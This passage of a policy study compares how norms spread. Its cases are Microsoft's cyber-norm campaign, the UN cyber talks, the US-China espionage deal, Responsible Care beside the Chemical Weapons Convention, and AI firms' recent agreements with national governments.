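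The two researchers looked for members' public explanations of why they had joined and found them for only 40 companies. Smaller firms often used these statements to associate themselves with Microsoft and Facebook. Members also disagreed about what they had signed. Some described it as an effort against cybercrime, while one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence.

### The Paris Call

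The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace is a non-binding declaration open to states, companies and other organisations. President Emmanuel Macron of France presented it on 12 November 2018. Accounts differ on who led the effort. Fortune (2018) reported that the French government had organised it after international talks failed. Microsoft says that it helped to launch the Call, and Gorwa and Peez describe a French initiative closely planned with the company. Whoever led, France gave the Call a government sponsor that could invite other governments to sign, which Microsoft could not provide.

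The result combined the two routes. There was one text, as in a forum, but each supporter joined separately, so no opponent could block it. The text's nine principles were much less demanding of governments than Smith's convention.

| Microsoft's demand in 2017 | Closest principle in the Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Do not attack companies or critical infrastructure | Help people and infrastructure to prevent attacks and recover from them |
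| Help companies to respond to attacks | The same principle |
| Report software flaws and do not stockpile them | None |
| Show restraint in developing cyberweapons | None |
| Prevent cyberweapons from spreading | Prevent the spread of malicious software and practices |
| Limit offensive operations | A general pledge to promote norms of responsible behaviour |

The other principles cover the internet's core systems, elections, theft of intellectual property, secure products and basic security habits. One discourages "hacking back", in which a victim attacks its attacker, so it restrains companies as well.

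Governments that already agreed with most of the Paris Call were quick to support it. Yates-Roberts's *The Record supports The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* gives 51 early signatories, among them all 28 EU members and 27 of NATO's 29. A year later, Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019) listed 74 states: 42 from Europe, 13 from Asia and the Pacific, ten from Latin America, eight from Africa, and Canada. The United States and the European Union joined on 11 November 2021, three years after the launch and under a new American president. The Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace*, now lists 81 states and 706 companies.

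The Call therefore passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states within its first year, but it then gained only seven more states, and nothing like a cascade followed. One likely reason is that the first supporters were what Caillaud and Tirole call champions, whose approval gave doubtful governments little information. Governments also lost nothing by staying out, since signatories did not deny them anything.

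Russia and China, whose conduct the norm most needed to change, never signed the Paris Call, but their companies were freer to do so. The French Foreign Ministry listed the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab among the supporters, and EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace* announced Huawei's accession in 2019.

There is little evidence that the Call changed anyone's behaviour. A group of supporters tried to design a cyberspace stability index, but the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss non-profit that helped lead the work, reported a lack of accessible data. Poland's case counts against the Call. The country signed in 2018, and in 2019 somebody repeatedly hacked the opposition campaign manager's phone using Pegasus, spyware that its Israeli maker sells only to governments. Polish officials later admitted that the state had bought it. One case cannot show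 how signatories behave in general, but the Call has no procedure for investigating such cases.

Lété (2021) makes the best case for the Paris Call in *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*. He values it as a place where companies, campaigners and governments can develop ideas and pass them on to the UN, and as a way to help countries put norms into practice. Microsoft and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, produced the paper jointly.

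### Criticisms of Microsoft's campaign

#### Self-interest

Gorwa and Peez trace the campaign to a loss of trust. In 2007 Microsoft became the first company in PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained data on foreign users from American technology firms. Snowden's documents exposed the programme in 2013. The NSA's access was not unlimited, contrary to some reports, but Microsoft sold to the public and depended on its reputation. Within months of the leak, the company was criticising government surveillance. A company that has tightened its own standards also has reason to want its competitors held to them.

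Microsoft does not deny that it benefits. Malisevic argues that people who trust the internet will use it more, which helps Microsoft and other businesses, including its rivals. Gorwa and Peez do not think self-interest explains everything. They ask why Facebook, Cisco and Dell would join the Tech Accord and then say nothing about it if it were only a publicity exercise. Microsoft's motive did not mislead governments, which could see it from the start and declined the proposed convention after examining it.

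#### Rules for states and loopholes for firms

The Tech Accord weakened the complaint that Microsoft wanted to bind only governments, without removing it. Members promise not to help attack innocent citizens and enterprises, but they could still help one state attack another. The accord also does not address lawful requests for data, through which a government can often get information it would otherwise have to obtain by hacking.

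Hurel and Lobato see Microsoft's approach as unusual because companies that promote norms typically start with their own conduct and their industry's, whereas Microsoft set out to change the behaviour of states. Liebetrau and Monsees (2023) argue in *Assembling Publics* that this shifts authority. Microsoft presents the technology industry as the protector of people whom states endanger, and security becomes partly a service that customers receive under contract, no longer only a right of citizens. Smith's "voice, not a vote" is a fair reply on treaties, but it does not cover what the company decides alone, such as whose systems to defend and on what terms.

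#### Vagueness

The Tech Accord consists of four points in eight sentences. Members promise to report on their progress, but no outsider checks it. Gorwa and Peez contrast it with the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies make commitments on privacy and censorship and submit to independent assessments every two years. They also criticise Smith for comparing technology firms to the Red Cross, which gives them the standing of humanitarian law without its obligations.

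Loose wording makes the accord easier to join, and informal standards sometimes become binding later. Maurer adds that outsiders can judge a company against a published promise, even if the promise invites charges of hypocrisy. This benefit is real but modest, and the accord's commitments are still voluntary after eight years.

### The United Nations track

Governments had been discussing this subject since 1998, when Russia proposed a UN resolution on information security. Russia wanted a treaty banning "information weapons". Western governments replied that existing international law already applied online and that no new treaty was needed. In 2004 the UN set up its first Group of Governmental Experts to discuss the matter without negotiating a treaty. Each group was small and worked by consensus, and states led the process throughout.

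Three of the first five UN expert groups agreed on a report. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report, by experts from twenty countries including the United States, Russia and China, added eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack its computer emergency response teams. The norms also encourage states to report software flaws and try to stop malicious tools from spreading, as Microsoft had proposed. That overlap is weak evidence of the company's influence, because the United States was promoting several similar norms and the experts met in private.

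The 2017 group broke down over how the law applies, including whether a state may respond to a cyberattack in self-defence. Cuba's expert objected that recognising such a right would legitimise war in cyberspace. In December 2018 the General Assembly passed two rival resolutions. Russia's, adopted by 119 votes to 46, created a working group open to every state, and the United States', adopted by 138 to 12, created another group of experts. At least 64 of the 193 members must have voted for both, which suggests that many governments cared more about continuing the talks than about their format.

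Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second open-ended group met from 2021 to 2025, continuing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Its first substantive session took place in New York in July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on building countries' capacity to protect it. Several organisations wanted to take part, but some governments objected. Some states complained that this shut out expertise, while others defended the right to object as part of the agreed rules.

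The text of the eleven norms survived the breakdown of 2017, the rival groups and a major war, but compliance has been weaker. In December 2015, months after the experts finished, hackers cut power to part of Ukraine, and observers wondered why no government called this a breach of the norms. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage, and several governments blamed Russia, but Broeders and van den Berg note that none said it had broken international law. Governments have since become more willing to invoke the norms. In May 2022 the EU blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network at the start of the invasion, and said this went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set.

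It remains unclear how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on the question, fewer than half the number that signed the Paris Call. This is perhaps because a legal position can be used against the state that takes it.

### The American-Chinese understanding of 2015

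The UN's eleven norms did not cover commercial espionage, in which a state steals business secrets to help its own companies. The United States negotiated directly with China on this issue after first applying pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US firms. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions for such theft, and that August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to impose them. A senior Chinese official flew to Washington for talks in early September. On 25 September Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

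Britain's similar deal with China and the G20's endorsement followed within about seven weeks, and Australia and Canada made their own agreements with China in 2017. China was the government being persuaded in each bilateral deal, so the sequence only resembles a persuasion cascade. Once China had made the promise to Washington, it had little to lose by repeating it to London or Canberra, and refusing would have been awkward. The G20 extended the principle to governments that had not been part of any of these talks. Microsoft had no comparable leverage, because it could not threaten sanctions and no single government's signature would have settled the matter for the rest.

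The evidence on whether China kept its word is mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the announcement, starting the day after it. FireEye, a competitor, reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by 72 groups it believed to be based in China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016.

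It is hard to credit the agreement alone for the decline, which FireEye dated from mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including public exposure of the hackers, the American charges and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The remaining hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection. The agreement probably reinforced a change that American pressure and Chinese politics had already begun.

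The agreement between the United States and China outlasted the Obama administration, but not by much. American and Chinese officials reaffirmed it in October 2017. Relations then worsened as the two countries entered a trade war, and in November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain and Australia joined in accusing China of breaking its promises, which China denied. These governments could cite the commitment in the G20 statement, but the statement provided no way to enforce it.

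In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world.

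## Chemicals: industry self-regulation and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Members of Microsoft's Tech Accord promise good conduct, but no outsider checks whether they keep that promise. Chemical companies have run a much larger self-regulation scheme, Responsible Care, since 1985, and it spread from one national trade association to the next. During the same period, states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention together in Geneva. The companies helped them write the treaty, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants.

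Comparing two norms in the same industry removes some differences between cases, but these two placed very different burdens on companies. Companies in Responsible Care were expected to spend money on cutting the pollution and accidents that their ordinary business caused. The convention banned weapons that almost no company wanted to sell, so most had to do little beyond paperwork and hosting inspectors.

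### How Responsible Care began

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how opinions of the company varied with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by the whole industry, so its own good record hardly helped. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) uses this finding to explain why Dow and other large companies wanted collective action.

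The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but members did not have to sign it. Several refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as a standard of care after an accident. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By then 96 per cent of the Canadian members had signed, according to *History of Responsible Care Canada*, published by the association under its present name, CIAC. In January 1985 the association voted unanimously to make the commitment compulsory for members.

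The Canadian companies also wanted to forestall or influence future regulation, which Moffet and colleagues list among the programme's main objectives, alongside regaining public trust. The Canadian government was reviewing its rules on toxic substances, and the companies had watched regulation multiply in the United States.

### From one national association to the next

The Canadians presented the idea in 1988 to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, their American counterpart, which adopted it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), date its members' vote to October 1989. The American industry had reason to act, because the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

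National associations then took the programme abroad through the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), founded in 1989. The council gave each association a list of required features to adapt, such as guiding principles, codes of practice and published indicators, instead of negotiating one detailed text. ICCA's *Responsible Care Status Report* (1996) lists some early adoptions: Australia in 1989, Austria and Belgium in 1991, Argentina and Brazil in 1992, and Chile in 1994.

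| Date | Reach of Responsible Care |
|---|---|
| January 1985 | Canada |
| December 1996 | 40 countries, with about 86 per cent of world chemical production |
| 2000 | 45 countries |
| 2005 | 52 national associations |
| End of 2017 | 62 associations in nearly 70 economies |
| 2025 | 64 associations in nearly 70 economies |

The later figures come from CIAC's *Our History* and ICCA's *2018 Responsible Care Status Report* (2018). Industry bodies count differently, and CIAC also gives a current total of 73 countries.

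In 1996 Responsible Care was below Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but it had already reached most of the critical states, since a country without a chemical industry has little to regulate. Growth then slowed, and in 2017 the council promised to start programmes in only five more countries by 2030.

Multinational companies helped spread the programme to other countries. Signatories of its global charter promise to take part in national programmes wherever they do significant business, and to help start new ones. By November 2018 more than 590 companies had signed. Associations that stayed out did not lose any market, so this was not a case of divide and conquer.

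Member participation also varied widely among the associations that had adopted the programme. In 1996 the associations in Canada and Australia required every member to take part. In Austria only about 10 per cent of members did, though they accounted for 40 per cent of chemical production. Across the 40 countries, participating companies made between 20 and 90 per cent of national chemical output.

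### Promises, checks and penalties

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours. They specified what companies should organise but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

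Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association's policy was to expel persistent violators, but it had expelled none. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Pressure on American members grew slowly. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the board decided in 1996 to give one of its committees the names of companies that lagged behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1994 a company could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review its programme, and about half the members had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but did not test how well the plan worked.

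Canada's association was stricter. It wrote the codes with a panel of twelve outside experts, including environmental and labour advocates, and introduced external verification of all members in 1994. It asked one company to leave for neglecting the required contact with the public. But members that broke the law were not automatically expelled. In 1995 Tioxide, a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental law. Officials of the programme admitted that keeping a violator damages the scheme's credibility, but that expelling one ends the association's influence over a company whose next accident will still hurt everyone.

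American chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and resell, set up their own version in 1991 and did punish members. In 1998 their association voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine companies that refused. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept the audits. Manufacturers' codes required them to check their distributors, and one common audit was less trouble for a distributor than a separate one from each supplier. A manufacturer could also stop dealing with a distributor that failed. Nash therefore suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

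### Why a scheme without penalties can attract polluters

A scheme that cannot monitor or punish its members faces two problems. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join (adverse selection), and any company that has joined can save money by neglecting its commitments (moral hazard).

Suppose public pressure, such as protests, lawsuits and inspections, costs a polluting company 7 a year and a clean one 2. Cleaning up costs 4, and belonging to the scheme costs 1 in fees and paperwork. If nobody checks the members, outsiders treat them all as clean, so pressure costs each member 2. If the scheme expels polluters, outsiders trust it and put no pressure on its members.

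| What the polluter does | Cost with no scheme | Cost with an unchecked scheme | Cost with a scheme that expels polluters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays outside and pollutes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stays outside and cleans up | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Joins and pollutes | – | 3 | Not possible |
| Joins and cleans up | – | 7 | 5 |

Without a scheme, the company cleans up, because cleaning up costs 6 and polluting costs 7. With an unchecked scheme, it joins and keeps polluting at a cost of 3, so the scheme increases pollution. If the scheme has real penalties, the company joins and cleans up. A company that was already clean has no reason to join the unchecked scheme, which would raise its costs from 2 to 3, but it gains from joining the strict one.

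Free riding is a related problem, because companies that do nothing still benefit when the industry's image improves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes this to the damage from a failure falling on the whole industry and not on the company at fault. A very large company may act anyway, because so much of the damage to the industry's reputation falls on it. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, concludes that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the free-riding minority to comply.

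### What members did about pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested these ideas with a public register in which American plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They compared members with the rest as follows:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent.
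2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted scored badly.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and measured how fast they improved from year to year.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their branch, as adverse selection would predict. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their data show no sign that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

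Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years. After 1990 non-members began to cut their emissions faster, while members kept cutting at about the same pace as before. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme shifted public attention to companies outside it.

A harder problem is that firms chose whether to join. If those with the most difficult plants signed up, members would lag even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey. Pressure on that plant may make the whole company more willing to join, and so bring its Louisiana plant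 into the programme, without directly making the Louisiana plant cleaner.

The published study followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to between three and four years of that decline. The method assumes that a company does not pass cleaner technology from one plant to another, which is debatable for a firm like Dow. The estimate also varies with the data and the model. The working paper, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction on average, and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the test. Neither study supports the programme's claim to cut pollution.

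Self-regulation seems to have worked better for accidents than for routine emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. Another method, pairing members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

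### Outside certification

The American association changed the programme after these criticisms began. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (October 2002) reported the industry's reply to the research, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. From 2005 every American member needed third-party certification.

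If certification exposed polluters, it should have corrected adverse selection. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the 2005 change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. These results don't rule out a small benefit, and members may already have prepared for the audits before 2005.

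The most likely explanation is that auditors were checking management systems rather than emissions, so a company with good procedures could pass despite high emissions. The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so the programme's contribution remains unknown. More than 30 national associations have promised to collect figures that others can verify, according to ICCA's *More than 30 National Responsible Care Associations Commit to Enhancing Safety*.

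### The long talks in Geneva

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. Chemical weapons came onto the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1968, but the talks stalled for years because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty with inspections anywhere at short notice, which many expected Moscow to refuse. When Moscow accepted the principle in 1987, Western governments began to worry about inspectors visiting their own secret sites.

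Outside events sped up the talks. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and against its own Kurdish population during the 1980s, and Western companies had sold it some of the chemicals and equipment. In early 1989 newspapers revealed that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Many chemicals with ordinary uses can be turned into weapons. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and textile dyes, and one further step turns it into mustard gas. Any useful treaty therefore had to cover civilian factories, which few diplomats understood.

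In March 1989 US Secretary of State James Baker announced a conference of governments and industry, which Australia hosted in Canberra that September. Officials from 66 countries attended, along with representatives of the companies responsible for most of the world's chemical production. The industry representatives declared support for a complete ban on chemical weapons and offered to help governments design it. Industry experts were also meeting the negotiators in Geneva.

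From 1988, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections, many at working chemical plants whose owners had agreed to them. Teams practised checking a plant's records, equipment and stocks against the owner's declarations, and companies could see which questions threatened their trade secrets. The governments reported the results to negotiators in Geneva, who used them in drafting the inspection rules.

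States still had to settle the main political questions, partly in bilateral talks. In 1989 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stocks, stop production and destroy most of what they had. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep 2 per cent of the US stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Australia offered a complete compromise text in March 1992, and the conference finished the treaty that September.

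In January 1993, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris within three days. The treaty needed 65 ratifications, which it reached in October 1996, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. By 2018 it had 193. The only UN members that had not joined were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### How the treaty reaches into factories

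Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and must pass laws that bind companies and individuals. The treaty groups civilian chemicals by how dangerous they are and how industry uses them.

| Group | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
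| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Plants declare it above one tonne a year; inspectors may visit above ten tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants declare it above 30 tonnes a year; inspectors may visit above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many everyday products | Large plants declare that they make them; inspectors may visit |

Each year companies report to an office of their own government, which sends a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW then inspects selected plants. It gives Schedule 2 sites at least 48 hours' notice, and its inspectors stay for up to four days. It gives sites in the two lower-risk groups five days' notice, and inspectors normally have 24 hours on site. Inspectors check the declaration against the plant and its records, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.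 The company may protect confidential information, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, when about 5,000 sites were open to them. The treaty limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants in any one country. The combined annual maximum is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, up to 20. The limit is therefore eight for a country with 100 sites and 20 for any country with 340 or more. In a country with 1,000 sites, an average plant could expect an inspection at most once in 50 years. Routine inspection at that rate deters a company from lying in its declaration, but would probably miss a small illegal batch made between visits.

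A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly for fear of a failed search or a retaliatory request.

The treaty also penalises states that stay outside. Members may not supply them with Schedule 1 chemicals, and since April 2000 may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only with an end-use certificate from the buyer's government. Every new member therefore shrank the market open to the remaining outsiders, much as in Segal's divide-and-conquer model. Unlike in that model, the penalty was written into a public text.

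The trade rules helped persuade the United States. Some senators opposed the treaty as unverifiable and a burden on business. The American chemical association lobbied for ratification and estimated that staying out could put up to $600 million in annual sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

### Why companies backed inspections of their own plants

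Companies supported the treaty for several reasons. The Iraqi and Libyan cases hurt the industry's reputation, which it was already trying to repair after Bhopal. Governments had also begun to control exports of weapons ingredients, and companies preferred one predictable set of rules to a growing number of national ones. Inspections looked likely in any case, so the industry gained more by shaping them than by opposing them. It wanted protection for trade secrets and limits that would spare plants with little connection to weapons.

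The treaty's low cost to industry mattered at least as much. A ban that applied to everyone took no business from law-abiding companies and put rivals willing to supply a weapons programme at risk of prosecution. The companies' cooperation on weapons is evidence that industry will support a treaty that costs it little, but the same companies probably would not have welcomed international inspectors with power over their emissions.

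### Breaches of the ban

Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the treaty's final deadline of 2012. The failures have come from governments that hid or used weapons, not from the companies that inspectors visit. Libya joined in 2004 but concealed some of its mustard gas, which a new government declared in 2011.

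Syria is the most serious case. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. An American-Russian deal led to the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014. But the government had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several of them. The investigation ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

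The treaty's members then acted through a body in which Russia had no veto, voting by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Between 2020 and 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. These measures did not stop the government from keeping hidden stocks. President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW teams in during 2025. The organisation believed more than 100 sites might need a visit.

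Russia's conduct raises doubts about whether a leading member is complying with the convention. Britain blamed Russia for using Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denied this. The convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the next year. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine. OPCW laboratories later found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids in war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches, but the OPCW did not say in its reports who had used it. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a vote in November 2023.

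### Speed, coverage, checking and durability

Responsible Care had its first adopter at once and reached 40 countries in eleven years. The convention was on the agenda for 24 years before its text was finished, and it bound no state for another four. But it reached a third of the world's countries within four years of signature, while Responsible Care took about three decades to come close to that share. Counting from the Canberra conference, the treaty took only three years to finish, but that ignores how much the earlier talks had settled.

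| | Responsible Care | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Companies, through national associations | States, with advice from companies |
| Reach | Nearly 70 economies, but not every company in them | 193 states, and all relevant companies within them |
| Checking | Self-assessment, later outside audits in some countries | Annual declarations and international inspectors |
| Consequence of a breach | Peer pressure, rarely loss of membership | Prosecution at home; for states, loss of votes and possible referral to the United Nations |
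| Record | No detectable cut in pollution due to the programme; probably fewer accidents before 2002 | Declared stocks destroyed; several states hid or used weapons |

The treaty's wider coverage matters most for free riders, because a company that leaves its trade association is still bound by national law. Peer pressure works only on members who care about it. The difference in how compliance is checked also matters, since Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement seemed to improve treaties' results.

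Both norms have lasted. Responsible Care has survived for forty years by changing its content, from plant safety to sustainability and, in Canada since 2022, diversity. Its sponsors can rewrite it whenever their interests change. Members of the convention can add chemicals to its schedules, as they did with Novichok, but one government cannot weaken the ban for the rest. Syria's breaches did not lead other members to leave, and the accused governments denied using chemical weapons rather than defending their use.

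The two efforts have also supported each other. The chemical council that promotes Responsible Care has had a joint steering committee with the OPCW since 2014 and contributes to the OPCW's work on inspections and training.

### Where self-regulation held off law

Companies used Responsible Care both to improve their conduct and to argue against regulation. In its 1996 report, the chemical council asked governments to recognise voluntary initiatives that could complement regulation and, "where appropriate, replace" it. Canada's association lobbied against parts of a bill that would have given the government more power over toxic substances, and increasingly cited the programme as a reason not to regulate its members. Moffet and colleagues record that federal officials became more willing to accept voluntary commitments in place of rules, such as on benzene emissions. They cannot say how much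 of this change the programme caused, because governments were consulting industry more in general at the time.

Self-regulation may need the backing of the law it is meant to replace. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the safety body that American nuclear power companies set up. That body could pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A vice-president of the Canadian chemical association agreed that voluntary programmes needed a government "willing to actually regulate" behind them.

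The argument continues in the United States, where the American Chemistry Council and other trade groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency in early 2025 to revisit a 2024 rule on preventing chemical accidents. The council cited Responsible Care as proof that its members put safety first (Indian Chemical News, *ACC welcomes regulatory action to get chemical safety program back on*, 2025). The best evidence for that claim is the estimate of fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001, when members had no compulsory outside audits. Researchers have found no further gain from the audits, which the council now presents as a strength.

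## AI companies' agreements with national governments since 2025

Chemical companies spread Responsible Care through their own trade associations, mostly without asking governments for anything, but the largest AI companies go to governments directly. Since early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed memoranda with one ministry after another, making them the main current example of companies engaging governments one at a time. Most of these agreements concern the use and sale of AI. The most common rule of conduct in them, that outside experts should test powerful models before release, came from governments.

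### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to spread what it called "democratic AI", meaning AI that people are free to direct as they choose, that governments do not use to amass control, and that companies sell in a competitive market. It offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and set up a fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project, which began in the United States. Side payments normally go from the promoter of a rule to the government that accepts it, but under this arrangement governments would also put money into the promoter's project.

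OpenAI's programme for national governments, now led by the former British finance minister George Osborne, initially aimed for ten projects. In January 2026, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* listed seven countries among the first partners in the company's education scheme: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and South Korea had signed memoranda with OpenAI in 2025, and Malta and Chile reached agreements in May and November 2026. The total is at least eleven countries, but many of these agreements are far smaller than the data centre projects OpenAI first had in mind.

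Osborne argues that countries should join because those that use AI well will pull ahead, and others may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. The disadvantage of staying out also drives later signatures in Segal's model. Osborne's own figures only partly support his argument. They show that people in some countries use ChatGPT's advanced features three times as much as people in others, but also that Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of its agent tools. Neither was on his list of partners, so people there evidently did not need a government agreement to use the tools heavily.

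The list also fits poorly with the aim of spreading democratic AI, since Freedom House, an American group that grades political rights, rates the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan "not free". OpenAI's launch announcement presented its offer as an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI. Buying from OpenAI would not stop a government from using the technology to watch its citizens, though the company could reasonably argue that these governments would otherwise buy Chinese systems.

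### Seven agreements compared

Anthropic has signed memoranda with Britain, Rwanda and Singapore, among others, and reached an agreement with Kenya in September 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a memorandum with Britain. Microsoft, which had spent a decade asking governments for limits on cyberattacks, signed one with Singapore.

| Agreement | Date | Legal status | Money or access | Rule of conduct |
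|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Britain | February 2025 | Non-binding MoU | Possible use of Claude, its AI model, in public services | Continued work with Britain's testing institute |
| OpenAI and Britain | July 2025 | Non-binding MoU | Possible investment in data centres and use in public services | Sharing technical information with the institute |
| Google DeepMind and Britain | December 2025 | Non-binding MoU | Early access to scientific models, and an automated laboratory | Joint safety research with the institute |
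| Anthropic and Rwanda | February 2026 | MoU | Access to Claude and training, mainly for health, education and government | None announced |
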